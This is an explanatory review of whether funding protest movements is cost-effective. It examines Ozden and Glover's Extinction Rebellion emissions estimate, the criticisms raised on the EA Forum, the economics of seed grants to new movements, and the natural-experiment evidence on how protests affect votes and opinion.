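# Ozden and Glover and their critics: is funding protest movements cost-effective?

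## What did Ozden and Glover claim, and how was the Extinction Rebellion estimate made?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good with given resources. Its members often compare charities by how much good they do per pound. For climate charities, a common measure is the tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), averted per pound spent. In 2021 the climate charity ranked highest in EA recommendations was the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), an American organisation that lobbies lawmakers for policies such as tax credits for carbon capture. Since late that year, some effective altruists have argued that donors could do more good by funding protest movements, meaning social movements that use protest as one of their main tactics. Others have disputed this, largely on the EA Forum, an online discussion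 site.

The argument began with an estimate of what one British group, Extinction Rebellion (XR), had achieved. XR launched in 2018 and called on the UK government to declare a climate emergency, reach net-zero emissions by 2025 and set up a citizens' assembly on climate policy. In April 2019 its supporters occupied five sites in central London, and police arrested many of them. *A case for nonviolent protest* (Ozden 2021) estimated that XR had averted 16 tonnes of CO2e for every pound it spent, 12 times as much as CATF. James Ozden had worked for at least two years for XR and for Animal Rebellion, which used similar tactics on behalf of animals. He disclosed this at the top of the paper and warned readers to expect some bias. CATF was a reasonable comparison because it also tries to change policy, though it approaches decision-makers directly while XR works through public pressure.

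### From 16 tonnes to 8

Ozden spent about 25 hours on the 2021 calculation. He put a 90% confidence interval of 0.4 to 32 around the factor of 12 and said he was 60% confident in the value. He wanted research into protest, and perhaps seed money for new groups. He did not propose giving money to XR, which he thought was past the point where donations did much.

That same month he founded Social Change Lab, a research organisation in London, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. Sam Glover, who had recently finished a master's degree in politics, joined as research manager, and the EA Infrastructure Fund paid their costs. In March 2022, Ozden and Glover repeated the 16 tonnes and the factor of 12 in *Initial research on social movements & protest*, but called them "far from conclusive" (JamesÖz and Glover, 2022; JamesÖz is Ozden's name on the forum).

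A month later Ozden made the case to philanthropists in Stanford Social Innovation Review. XR's figure there was 13 tonnes, still 12 times CATF's. He put the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, at about 5 tonnes per dollar, 6 times CATF's, using numbers from the charity evaluator Giving Green that are separately disputed. He was more guarded in a follow-up, *How effective are protests?*, where he wrote that most protest groups achieve very little, that a few could transform society, and that he hesitated to recommend any of them directly.

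In the July 2022 joint report with Glover, Social Change Lab estimated XR's effect at a median of 8 tonnes per pound, with a range of 0.1 to 71, and called this "our most uncertain finding". A commenter on the forum summary of that report quoted the 2021 paper as claiming 16 tonnes but only 7 times CATF's effect, with a range of 0.2 to 18.

The 2021 paper contains three estimates in tonnes, and their central values average 12.9. This is the magazine article's 13, and dividing it by CATF's central figure of 1.09 gives the factor of 12. The 16 does not fit this calculation, and Ozden does not explain it. Dividing the July report's 8 and 71 by CATF's central and high figures gives the commenter's 7 and 18, so the commenter probably had an old tonnage next to a revised multiple. Social Change Lab does not explain in its posted summary why the estimate itself fell to 8.

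### The four measures

Ozden counted as costs the £503,513 that XR's central UK organisation spent from its launch in July 2018 until May 2019. He counted four policy changes as benefits. He estimated the size of each change, multiplied it by an attribution share (the fraction of a policy change credited to one organisation) and divided by the spending. The results are in tonnes of CO2e per pound spent, except for climate finance, which is in pounds of government money per pound spent.

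| Policy change | XR's share of the credit | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councils' earlier net-zero dates | 10–50% | 0.2 | 31 | 340 |
| UK emissions target for 2035 | 1–10% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| UK net-zero target for 2050 | a 5% chance of preventing a two-year delay | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| *CATF, for comparison* | | 0.31 | 1.09 | 3.88 |
| UK climate finance (£ per £) | 0.1–5% | 8 | 77 | 387 |

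Climate finance is the easiest to follow. The UK government budgeted £5.8 billion of international climate finance for 2016 to 2021 and £11.6 billion for 2021 to 2026. Ozden assumed that roughly £2 billion of the increase would have come anyway, because the budget had grown by about that much in the period before. This left £3.87 billion, of which he gave XR 1%:

1% × £3.87 billion = £38.7 million

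£38.7 million ÷ £503,513 ≈ 77

So with a share of 1%, each pound XR spent led to about £77 of extra government money. Changing only the share to 0.1% gives £7.70, and changing it to 5% gives about £384 (Ozden got £387 because he rounded the spending to £0.5 million). Ozden explained the 1% by imagining 100 worlds without XR, in one of which the budget would have grown only by its usual amount.

XR did not campaign for climate finance, and Ozden admitted to having "very little understanding" of its role there. His benchmark for this measure was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank whose advocacy for clean-energy research he put at 28 dollars per dollar. XR beats that only if its share was above about 0.4%, so the comparison depends on his guess at that share. It is hard to see how talking to officials could distinguish 0.3% from 1%. Ozden also accepted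 that money for clean-energy research may do more good than the same sum of general climate finance.

The council measure matters far more, since it supplies 80% of the average behind the factor of 12. By Ozden's count 300 of 404 UK councils had declared a climate emergency and proposed a net-zero date, and none had declared one before XR launched. Of 238 councils in one survey, 149 had by September 2019 chosen 2030 or sooner, against a national date of 2050. Ozden gave XR 30% of the credit for the shift. He did not expect the councils to keep their word in full. His central case has half of about 180 councils reaching net zero in 2040, ten years ahead of the old date:

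30% credit × 10 years × 90 councils × yearly emissions per council ÷ £503,513 = 31 tonnes per pound

Working backwards from this gives about 58,000 tonnes a year for each council. If the credit is 10%, the council figure falls to about 10 tonnes per pound and the average of the three measures falls to 6, which is between five and six times the figure for CATF. If the credit is 50%, the council figure is 52 and the average is about 20, or 18 times the CATF figure.

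Those swings are large, but much smaller than the table's range of 0.2 to 340. Most of the uncertainty must come from elsewhere, probably from the carbon estimates. Ozden cited an estimate by the Committee on Climate Change, the government's advisory body, that councils directly cause 2–5% of the emissions in their areas and have strong influence over another 33%. A net-zero pledge therefore covers far less if it applies only to a council's own buildings and vehicles than if it applies to the whole district. If every other central assumption held, the council measure alone would match CATF even if XR deserved only about 1% of the credit for it. The 30% that critics attacked was, on this measure, one of the estimate's less important weaknesses.

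The "10 years" may also be wrong. Ozden wrote that he assumed councils' emissions fall in a straight line, in which case finishing the cuts ten years sooner saves only five years' worth of today's emissions, because emissions in the later years would have been low anyway. Unless the yearly figure already allows for this, the council estimate is twice what it should be. Halving it would bring the three-measure average to 7.7 tonnes, close to the 8 tonnes in the July 2022 report, though that may be a coincidence.

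The two national targets add less to the estimate. In April 2021 the UK committed to cutting emissions by 78% from 1990 levels by 2035. Its earlier pledge was 68% by 2030, which Ozden extended to about 74% by 2035, so the new target meant an extra cut equal to 4% of 1990 emissions. He credited XR with 1% to 10% of that extra cut. The 2050 target became law in June 2019. Ozden assumed that without XR, the UK would have adopted its climate targets some years later and been more likely to miss the 2050 date. He guessed that without XR there was a 5% chance the UK would meet the target two years late.

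### Putting the numbers together

Averaging the three tonnage figures is odd, because an average suits several estimates of one quantity and these figures are for three different policy changes. If XR deserves the share of credit it was given for each change, the effects should be added, which gives 39 tonnes per pound instead of 13. But the effects overlap, since councils' emissions are part of the national total, and a council that cuts early may only make it easier for the government to reach a target it had to meet anyway. The average could therefore be too high or too low.

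The interval of 0.4 to 32 is too narrow. It matches the results of dividing XR's low average by CATF's low figure, and XR's high average by CATF's high figure. That treats the two estimates as if they would both be too high or both too low. Dividing XR's low average by CATF's high figure gives 0.03, and dividing XR's high average by CATF's low figure gives nearly 400. Neither extreme is likely, but a reader who takes 0.4 as close to the worst case will underestimate how uncertain the calculation is.

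The cost estimate is as uncertain as the benefit estimate. Ozden stopped counting XR's spending in May 2019, but the UK did not adopt the 2035 target until April 2021. If XR was still influencing ministers by then, some of its later spending should be counted too. Donors had given XR £1,032,817 by May 2019, about twice what it had spent, because donations rose sharply after the April 2019 protests. Dividing by donations instead of spending would roughly halve every figure in the table.

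XR ran mostly on volunteers, and Ozden assigned no cost to their time, reasoning that few of them would otherwise have done anything as useful for the climate. That may be true, but at £10 an hour, about 50,000 hours of volunteering would equal XR's entire spending for the period, and a thousand people giving 50 hours each would reach that total. Donors who care only about the return on their money can leave this time out, but anyone asking whether protest is an efficient use of a movement's resources has to count it.

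### The quarrel over attribution

Ozden chose his attribution shares using a list of questions from Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. The questions covered how crowded the field was, what each group did, whether the dates fit, whether the group started something or merely joined it, and whether the government would have acted anyway. He also spoke to two civil servants, neither of whom had worked directly on the policies in question. Both were confident that XR had raised ambition in government. One account was that after the April 2019 protests the department responsible for climate policy commissioned an internal report on how hard it would be to reach net zero by 2025, a date that only XR was pushing. This is decent evidence that officials were listening, but it does not justify a specific share such as 1% or 30%.

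Soon after the paper appeared, a commenter on the EA Forum objected that its results relied too heavily on subjective guesses about XR's influence to be much use. Ozden replied that this depended on what they were used for. He agreed that the work could not justify moving tens of millions of pounds to protest groups, but said it had raised his upper bound for XR's effect. Beforehand, he had thought XR might be anywhere from harmful to about as good as CATF. He had also noticed that he was asking whether he *could* believe favourable evidence instead of whether he *had to*, so he had cut his attribution shares several times.

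Another commenter questioned Ozden's reasons for the council share. Ozden had partly justified it by XR's "huge popularity", but YouGov polling showed that 38% of people disliked XR, making it the second most disliked organisation on a list of well-known charities. Ozden conceded that "popularity" was the wrong word but did not change the share. He said he had meant that XR was famous, and that the share rested mainly on its demand for net zero by 2025 and on the 200 to 300 local groups that were lobbying councils at its peak.

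A harder problem is that XR rose at the same time as other possible causes of concern about the climate. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, and the strikes that followed drew 1.4 million people worldwide in March 2019. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, published its warning about 1.5°C of warming. David Attenborough's climate documentaries reached British television in 2019. XR may have benefited from this growing concern more than it caused it. Ozden listed most of these rival causes himself. He replied that XR's first actions, in October and November 2018, came before the big school strikes, that the strikes offered adults little to join, and that no one else was demanding an emergency declaration.

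Ozden's best point is about the emergency declaration. Parliament debated the issue after the April protests and declared an emergency on 1 May 2019, in the terms XR had asked for. But Ozden himself says a declaration can pass quickly because it has no tangible effect on spending or priorities, and he does not include it in his estimate of the tonnes of emissions avoided. The policies he does include had many other causes. Polls do not separate XR's effect from other causes either. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), published by the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds protest groups, cites a rise from 17% to 29% in the share of Britons naming the environment among the country's top three issues around the time of XR's April 2019 protests, but the school strikes took place in the same months.

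The timing of council pledges is better evidence, because it varies from place to place. The first two came in November 2018, one just before XR's large protest that month and one just after, and pledges became more frequent after April 2019. Places with strong XR groups, such as Bristol, tended to pledge early. Ozden recognised that XR may not explain this, because green towns produce both activists and green councils, and Bristol already had a mayor who favoured climate action.

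Critics also argued that announcing a net-zero target a year or two sooner would not necessarily bring net zero forward by the same amount, and could easily make no difference to when it was reached. Ozden agreed. He said he put little weight on any one calculation and relied instead on four independent ones, academic studies and interviews, which all pointed in the same direction.

The four estimates are not very independent. Weak estimates support one another when their errors are unrelated, because one that is too high may be offset by another that is too low. Here, one author set all the shares from much the same polls and conversations, and all four estimates divide by the same spending figure. If XR did less to shift British politics than he believed, all four are too high. Only the council measure has much evidence of its own, from the local groups and the local timing. The estimates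 also differ widely, with central values ranging from 1.7 to 31 tonnes. Each exceeds CATF's central figure, but in the pessimistic case each falls below CATF's low figure.

None of the pessimistic figures is negative. Another commenter pointed out that if these figures mark the bottom 5% of possibilities, Ozden was at least 95% sure that XR had not made emissions worse. He discussed how it might have done so, by putting people off climate action, polarising the issue or spreading fatalism, but he judged these effects small and left them out of the numbers. 95% seems too confident for a group that so many people disliked.

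### The council pledges since

The largest part of the estimate is a forecast about local government, and most of the pledges behind it are not due until 2030, so as of December 2026 the emissions cuts are still projections. Missed 2030 deadlines would not refute Ozden, whose central case already assumed that half the councils would be ten years late and the other half would contribute nothing. Falling council emissions would not be enough to confirm the estimate, because the national grid is getting cleaner for everyone. Councils that pledged early would have to be cutting emissions faster than they would have under the 2050 date.

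If they are not, the council estimate drops to zero and the average of the three measures falls to 2.6 tonnes per pound. That is still more than twice CATF's central figure, but it would depend entirely on the two national targets, where XR's share was a guess of a few per cent that the local evidence does not help to refine.

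## Would a donation to a new protest movement do as well as Extinction Rebellion did?

Even if the 2021 estimate is right and XR averted 16 tonnes of CO2e for every pound it spent, the next pound donated to a protest movement may well avert less. XR's returns could fall as its budget grows, and a new group might never achieve as much as XR did.

### The next pound

A commenter on the EA Forum objected that Ozden had compared an average figure with a marginal one. XR's cost-effectiveness figure is everything the group achieved divided by everything it spent, while the commenter took CATF's to be the good done by the next pound given. The commenter doubted that a 10% larger budget would have increased XR's effect on emissions by anything like 10%, because much of its impact probably came from volunteers, and extra money does not bring in volunteers at the same rate. If so, XR's average overstates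 what further donations would achieve.

XR's finances support the objection. A pound given in May 2019 would have joined about £529,000 still waiting to be used.

Ozden agreed that XR had stopped being cost-effective at the margin by about June 2019, when it was famous enough to raise money from the public. He wanted donors to fund the year before a movement launches instead. He estimated that six to eight committed people working full time could prepare a launch in that year for about £100,000, since activists accept wages of £12,000 to £20,000. Few foundations fund groups this young, so founders usually prepare in their spare time, which takes years or leaves the work half done. Once launched, a successful group can raise money from people who would never have given to an EA charity.

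This is a reasonable account of why early money might matter most, but the XR estimate does not measure the effect of early money. It covers the ten months or so after the launch of a group that was already succeeding. The new group would probably not be a climate group either, because Ozden thought climate protest was already crowded. He suggested animal welfare, pandemics, nuclear weapons and voting reform, among other causes. A donor would then need to compare the new group with the best charity in its field, and tonnes of CO2e could only be a proxy for whatever good the group might do.

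### The odds of another XR

Ozden assumed that other highly effective protest groups would come within a factor of ten of XR's cost-effectiveness. Even if that is right, a donor cannot fund only the effective ones. People estimated XR's cost-effectiveness because it had succeeded, while groups that started with similar hopes and collapsed left no policy changes to count. Social Change Lab's July 2022 report has the same limitation by design, since it concentrated on movements with at least 1,000 active participants and left how often a group does very well to later research.

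*Social Activism* (Hautala, 2026), a report for the EA-influenced organisation Christians for Impact, cites a review of 2,809 protests in 101 countries, which found that 42% of the protests achieved something. The review counted almost any response that went some way towards the protesters' demands. It also covered only movements that had already begun protesting, so the 42% figure leaves out a seed funder's risk of backing one that never does.

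When Ozden wrote that £100,000 would buy "reasonable chances of success", Rose, a commenter with a background in history, questioned the odds. Rose thought the vast majority of potential movements never get off the ground, and found a success rate of 0.1% plausible and anything above 1% somewhat implausible. Ozden largely agreed, putting the chance of reaching Extinction Rebellion's (XR's) scale at 0.1% to 1%, but he thought smaller successes were more likely. He guessed that Animal Rebellion had been 1% to 10% as successful as XR and that a new group had about a 10% chance of matching Animal Rebellion, though he warned that these guesses could be totally wrong.

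They are enough for an illustration, though not for a forecast. Take a £100,000 seed grant, and compare it with giving the same money to CATF:

XR's total effect: 16 × £503,513 = 8,056,208 tonnes

CATF's rate, if XR did 12 times better: 16 ÷ 12 = 1.33 tonnes per pound

£100,000 given to CATF: 133,333 tonnes

Break-even chance of another XR: 133,333 ÷ 8,056,208 ≈ 1.7%

The seed grant needs a 1.7% chance of producing another XR, above both Ozden's and Rose's ranges. Smaller successes help, as shown in the table, which gives the expected tonnes averted per pound of seed money and, in brackets, that figure as a percentage of CATF's rate.

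| Chance of another XR | No smaller successes | Plus a 10% chance of a group 1% as successful as XR | Plus a 10% chance of a group 10% as successful as XR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08 (6%) | 0.16 (12%) | 0.89 (66%) |
| 1% | 0.81 (60%) | 0.89 (66%) | 1.61 (121%) |

The seed grant beats CATF only when both of Ozden's guesses are at their most favourable. A 10% chance of a group one-tenth as successful as XR is worth the same as a 1% chance of another XR. The case for seed grants therefore depends as much on what Animal Rebellion achieved as on what XR did, and Ozden's figure for Animal Rebellion is far rougher than the one for XR.

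The example is generous to the seed funder because it gives the funder full credit for everything the movement later does. If the funder gets credit only for its share of XR-sized spending, about a fifth, the break-even chance rises to 8.3%. If instead the funder gets full credit but half of the successful groups would have launched without the grant, the break-even chance is 3.3%. The example also assumes that failed movements do no harm. A one-in-ten chance of doing damage on 1% of XR's scale would cancel a 0.1% chance of another XR.

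The break-even chance depends on how well XR did relative to CATF, not on the absolute tonnage. If XR did 7 times better, as the July 2022 figure implies, the seed grant needs a 2.8% chance. At the top of Ozden's range, where XR did 32 times better, the grant needs only a 0.6% chance, so a 1% chance would make it a good buy. At the bottom, where XR did less than half as well as CATF, the grant needs a 50% chance.

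### Hits-based giving

Ozden called early protest groups a good opportunity for hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that are likely to fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for the rest. A low success rate alone is not an objection to this approach. In the example, another XR would be worth about 60 grants of £100,000 to CATF, so a funder could fund 59 complete failures for each success and still do about as much good as by giving the money to CATF.

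The funder would have to make many grants, though, and Ozden was not asking for a large programme. He said he did not want to divert £1 million or more of EA money to social movements, which limits the number of £100,000 grants to about ten. If each grant has a 1% chance of producing another XR, ten grants have roughly a 10% chance of producing at least one, and that falls to about 1% if each grant's chance is 0.1%. Either way, the most likely result is no XR, and the funder would have learned little about which rate was right. The funder would learn more from smaller successes, since about one grant in ten should produce something like Animal Rebellion if Ozden is right.

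Choosing groups well would help a funder more than a larger budget would. If the average new group has a 1% chance of becoming another XR, a funder needs to find groups 1.7 times as promising as the average. If the average chance is 0.1%, it needs groups 17 times as promising. Some improvement should be easy, because Rose's low rate includes attempts that no sensible funder would consider, but a seventeenfold improvement would be hard for any funder to achieve.

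In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Ozden gave funders five things to look for:

- a clear purpose and shared values
- a strategy that explains how the group's tactics will lead to its goals
- agreed rules for making decisions, paying activists and dealing with harmful behaviour
- ambitions to grow, with plans for training and absorbing new people
- a diverse membership with a united message

He thought funders could spot several of these early, and suggested asking organisers whether their systems would still work if 100, 1,000 or 10,000 people joined. He thought Occupy, the 2011 protest movement against inequality, fell short on the first because it lacked a succinct vision of what it wanted.

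These questions are sensible and would rule out some hopeless applicants. But Ozden drew them largely from famous movements whose results he already knew, and he did not show that a funder could use them to predict success. A funder could easily have marked XR down for bad planning. By Ozden's account, its organisers chose to occupy five sites in April 2019 instead of one "based mostly on hope", with little idea of how many people would come. Hautala also quotes Ozden as saying that context probably matters more than lessons from earlier movements, which is a reason to doubt any checklist.

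Funders who distrust their own judgement can give through intermediaries such as the Climate Emergency Fund, or pay for training that many groups share. Ozden considered shared training less risky. A donor who uses an intermediary relies on its ability to pick successful groups, which may be better than the donor's own but still needs a track record to support it.

### Founders, slogans and reputations

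Another commenter noticed that Ozden described movement founders as both easy and hard to find. He had written that a launch needs only a few people, most of them without specialist knowledge, but also that XR's founders had a rare mix of skills and would have been hard to replace. If founders are common, movements should appear without help from EA when the time is right, and if they are rare, a lack of money may not be the obstacle. The two claims are compatible if a launch needs few people but at least some of them must be exceptional. Ozden also said that a new group needs two or more experienced organisers. In that case, seed money is useful only where a capable team already exists and cannot afford to work full time, so donors would have to find such a team because £100,000 would not create one.

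The same commenter suspected that movements grow in ways EA should not want to copy, such as by exaggerating claims and focusing on turnout over results. Ozden had acknowledged that XR was accused of overstating the risk of social collapse. When someone else raised a similar worry, he agreed that careful reasoning and catchy slogans were in tension, and said he had no clear answer. His paper argues that a movement founded on EA values would at least be better than one that arose without them. That is plausible at the start, but volunteers who join later may not share the founders' values, and a movement that needs thousands of them cannot be very selective.

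XR's unpopularity also posed a risk to its funders. One commenter thought that publicly endorsing XR at its height could have damaged EA's reputation, partly because people disliked XR's tactics and partly because its careless use of evidence might have led them to question EA's own. Ozden agreed that the risk was significant and said he had always assumed support would be "behind-the-scenes". Someone else pointed out that secret funding could do more damage if it were discovered, and would feed conspiracy theories. This seems right, because an organisation that asks donors to trust its openness about evidence has a lot to lose by hiding its grants. Funding a group before it becomes notorious reduces the risk only for a while, since groups that succeed will attract attention.

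### The Sunrise Movement dispute

A successful movement may also use its influence badly. A volunteer for Citizens' Climate Lobby, an American group that campaigns for a carbon tax, complained that organisations like XR rarely call for the most effective climate policies, such as carbon pricing, nuclear power and carbon capture, and sometimes oppose them. The volunteer thought a lack of public concern was no longer the main obstacle to cutting emissions.

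Effective altruists had already had much of this argument about the Sunrise Movement. Giving Green recommended donations to Sunrise's education fund as well as to CATF. In January 2021 Alex Lawsen, a forecaster and volunteer researcher for a charity evaluator, criticised the choice in an EA Forum post. Lawsen argued that Sunrise did not obviously need the money. Its revenue had grown almost tenfold between 2015 and 2018 and quadrupled the following year, while Giving Green's evidence that donors neglected climate activism dated from 2011 to 2015. Lawsen also feared that donations might do harm, because Sunrise's strategy of polarising the climate debate could wreck the cross-party agreement that CATF's work relied on.

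Johannes Ackva, who leads climate work at Founders Pledge, supported the criticism with newer figures. Foundations spent about $100 million a year on public engagement with climate change in the US between 2015 and 2019, about 27% of their US climate giving. Ackva thought the rise of climate activism had probably been good overall and that Sunrise might have been a great bet four years earlier, but he saw little reason to think extra money would achieve much in 2021.

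Dan Stein of Giving Green replied that Sunrise had helped make climate a priority for the Biden administration and that continued pressure would be needed to keep it there. Stein thought CATF was more likely to bring about incremental change, while Sunrise had a smaller chance of changing something fundamental. Stein saw no unbiased way to quantify that trade-off and thought a model would give false precision. This warning about models is fair, but it leaves the point about Sunrise's growth unanswered, and a donor still has to choose between the two groups. Stein accepted that the old spending data was a weakness and promised a better explanation of the recommendation.

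Giving Green dropped Sunrise from its top charities later in 2021. It cited internal conflict, the lack of a clear strategy and the strain of growing from $50,000 in 2017 to $15 million in 2020, but it remained optimistic about what Sunrise could achieve. Ozden wrote that the concerns about Sunrise had "significantly weakened" his belief that certain movements are effective.

The episode partly supports his case for giving early, since even a leading critic thought Sunrise might have been worth funding when it was small, though that is much easier to say in hindsight. The critics did not oppose all risky early grants. Founders Pledge had recently given TerraPraxis, a small clean-energy group, more than five times the most it had ever received from donors in a year. Protest groups therefore have to compete for funding with other risky early-stage groups as well as with established charities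 like CATF.

### Where funders stand now

In mid-2022 Ozden said he was unsure whether he would start more climate protest groups in Britain, even if he could do it by pressing a button. He thought general awareness-raising had become less useful there than three or four years earlier, because most people were already concerned. He saw more promise in campaigns against particular projects, such as new oil fields, and in countries where concern was lower.

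Climate funders in the EA tradition still favour approaches other than protest. The themes in Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025) include innovation policy in the US and Europe, and building support for climate action among conservatives (the "Ecoright"). This is close to what Ackva argued for in 2021. The Climate Emergency Fund was still arguing for protest in April 2026.

Hautala, who assessed activism as a route to impact across many causes, does not recommend activism as a priority but advises funders to back selected campaigns with a clear strategy and capable leaders. Hautala also describes a Social Change Lab survey of 100 funders, most of whom were open to supporting activists. The funders worried mainly about how a grant would reflect on them, whether activism works, how to pay informal groups and which groups to choose. In interviews, grantmakers seemed more willing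 to take risks than their boards. Pooled funds could ease several of these worries by making each funder less closely associated with any one protest, and they need not be secret.

Social Change Lab more recently estimated the cost-effectiveness of Insulate Britain, a group that blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better home insulation. According to Hautala, it found that the campaign may have been as cost-effective as CATF at averting emissions. That is a much more modest claim than 12 times, and it again concerns a prominent group judged after the event. The protests also cost people other than donors. The national roads agency told the High Court that three days of them had cost the economy about £900,000, more than XR's central organisation spent in its first ten months.

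## Do protests change opinions, votes and policy?

Any case for funding protest assumes that protests change what people think, how they vote or what governments do. For their July 2022 report, Ozden and Glover spent six months looking for evidence of these effects. They reviewed academic studies, commissioned opinion polls, and interviewed academics, movement experts and policymakers.

Some of the studies were natural experiments, which use a chance event, such as rain on the day of a protest, in place of random assignment. Across four movements, these suggested that protests shifted voting by about 1 to 6 percentage points. Shifts in public opinion ranged from 2% to 10%. Ozden and Glover had strong confidence that protests can have short-term effects, medium confidence that they affect votes and opinion, and low confidence that they affect policy. They had little evidence on long-term effects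 because, according to Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review*, studies that can establish causes nearly always cover short or medium periods.

Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov polls about Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposes new fossil fuel projects. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people on each of three dates in spring 2022: before a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil and XR, during it, and after most of it. The protesters blockaded oil depots and glued themselves to government buildings. In the last survey, 56% of respondents opposed the Just Stop Oil protests and 18% supported them, but there was no sign of backfire, which is when a protest lowers support for its own cause. The average score for support of the group's goals went from 4.61 to 4.67, and the margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 0.05.

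The share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. Social Change Lab called this weak evidence. After it corrected for testing several measures at once, the p-value was 0.09, which means roughly that chance alone would produce a change this large 9% of the time, while researchers usually require less than 5%. It equated the 2.6-point rise with 1.7 million people, but that figure seems to include children, and the number of adults would be nearer 1.4 million. Respondents were not significantly more willing to donate, volunteer or join civil disobedience.

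A major UN climate report and a new government energy strategy both came out between the first two surveys and could have affected the answers. A commenter thought the last survey, on 19 April, came too soon to detect a backlash. Ozden expected some sign of a backlash at the height of the disruption, but accepted that the surveys would have missed a later change.

### Peacock's objections

Jacob Peacock, who works for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, wrote the most detailed criticism of the report. After spending about three hours on the material, he wrote on the EA Forum that the report's methods had severe flaws and that it had not changed his views at all.

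He objected that Ozden and Glover had rated the strength of evidence by counting supportive studies, so that three to six meant "medium" and seven or more meant "strong". If researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would give significant results by chance, and a count would make it look well supported. Ozden replied that they should have written "the percentage of total papers", and that they had not excluded any study for finding little or no effect. When Peacock asked whether the ratings had really used percentages, Ozden did not answer directly. The voting claim had five supporting studies and was rated "medium", which is the rating the counting rule would give.

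Ozden also argued that chance could hardly explain the voting studies. He put the probability of five positive results out of five at 0.0003%. The correct figure is ten times smaller:

0.05⁵ = 0.0000003, or about 0.00003%

But he had also said that only four of the five had found clearly positive effects, and the probability of at least four is about 0.003%. All these numbers are tiny, so the slip matters little, but the assumptions behind them matter more. The calculation treats the studies as independent and assumes that no null results went unpublished, although Ozden conceded some publication bias. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would take around 100 studies to produce five false successes, which is too many for such a small field. If researchers' freedom to choose among outcomes and methods raised that rate to 30%, about 17 studies would be enough.

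A more important rival explanation than chance is that protests tend to happen where people already support the cause, so a study can find a strong link between protests and votes even if the protests changed nothing. Two of the five studies were purely observational and could not rule this out.

Peacock's second objection was that the polling could hide a real backlash, because seeing a protest might make people feel they should sound concerned about the climate. Ozden replied that only 18% supported the protests, so any such pressure would more likely make people sound less concerned. Peacock rightly responded that someone can dislike protesters and still want to seem green. But to hide a backlash, the pressure would have to cancel it almost exactly on several different questions, so a small or zero effect is the simpler explanation. Ozden said he had given the polling less weight than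 any of his other evidence.

Peacock also worried that a report about "unusually influential" movements had chosen its cases because they succeeded. Ozden said he was only describing what academics choose to study, and that there are almost no studies of small protests. That clears him of discarding bad results, but donors still lack evidence about small groups.

The last dispute was over confidence ratings. Ozden and Glover used a scale from 0 to 100% and labelled its low end "highly uncertain". Peacock noted that someone who is 1% confident that protests have a large effect is nearly certain that they do not. Ozden explained that each percentage was the chance that the chosen answer was right, and said other readers had understood the ratings.

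Peacock then revised his comment. He accepted that three of his four points came from unclear writing and said he now put "somewhat more credence" in parts of the work. He still objected to the polling and thought the conclusions were overconfident.

### How rain can stand in for an experiment

The rainfall method is a way round the problem that protests happen where support is already growing. Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used it to study the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. In outline, it works like this:

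1. Compare each county's rainfall on the day of the rallies with what is normal for that place and date, so that counties with wet climates do not count as unlucky.
2. Check that rain kept people away from the rallies.
3. Compare later election results in rainy and dry counties. Nobody chose where it would rain, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.
4. Check that rain on the day of the rallies does not "predict" an election held before them. If it does, the groups were different to begin with.
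5. Repeat the analysis with rain on other dates, when there were no rallies. Rain on the real date should stand out.

The Republican vote at the 2010 midterm elections was lower, by 1.04% of the population, in places where it had rained on the rallies. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict the 2008 result, and its effect on the 2010 vote was larger than that of rain on almost any of 627 placebo dates. The Democratic vote did not rise in those places, so the rallies probably worked more by getting sympathisers to vote than by converting opponents.

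Each extra protester brought about 12.6 extra Republican votes, far more than the one vote each protester could cast. This estimate depends on the assumption that rain affected the election only through the rallies. Mellon (2024) lists 194 ways weather might break that assumption in studies of this kind. The placebo dates are a good defence, because most other effects of rain should appear on other days too. They also help because one storm wets many neighbouring counties, so the 2,758 counties provide far fewer independent observations.

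### Dickens's review

In April 2025 Michael Dickens, a writer on the EA Forum, reviewed the evidence on protest and checked Ozden and Glover's claims against it. He set aside laboratory and observational studies and found five natural experiments. He disclosed that he had donated in 2024 to PauseAI US, which protests for a halt to frontier AI development, and that he would prefer to find that protests work.

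The table gives the main effect of each set of protests in percentage points, with the standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved the estimate) in brackets.

| Protests | Outcome | Effect | In Dickens's main average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.55 (0.69) | Yes |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates | +2.48 (0.64) | Yes |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Share wanting more environmental spending | +0.90 (0.53) | Yes |
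| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 (1.2) | No, it failed placebo tests |
| Violent protests, 1960s | Democratic vote share among white voters | −5.56 (2.48) | No, the protests were violent |

Dickens left out the Black Lives Matter study because rain seemed to affect the 2020 election even when it fell outside the protest period. Six of the study's nine placebo periods gave significant results, and one that began almost a month before the protests had nearly as large an effect as the real period. The researchers suggested this was because a wet spring often leads into a wet summer. Dickens doubted that explanation, since the Tea Party and Earth Day studies did not have the same problem. Including the study would have raised his average slightly, so leaving it out did not inflate his estimate.

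The average of the three remaining effects is 1.59 points, with a p-value of 0.001. Because it combines two kinds of vote with an opinion poll, it is rough evidence that protests have effects, not a forecast for any one election. It may be too low, because people sometimes protest in the rain and the method doesn't count the effects of those protests.

The estimate may also be too high if researchers have left null results unpublished. Dickens tested this by adding, for each study, a hypothetical study of equal precision that found no effect. The average fell to 0.80 points and the p-value rose to 0.049, only just significant. Adding these studies necessarily halves the average, so the p-value is the informative result. There is some reason to suspect publication bias in this field. In a review of mostly laboratory studies of protest, the average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published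 work and 0.22 in unpublished work, though the gap disappeared once the reviewers accounted for differences between the protests.

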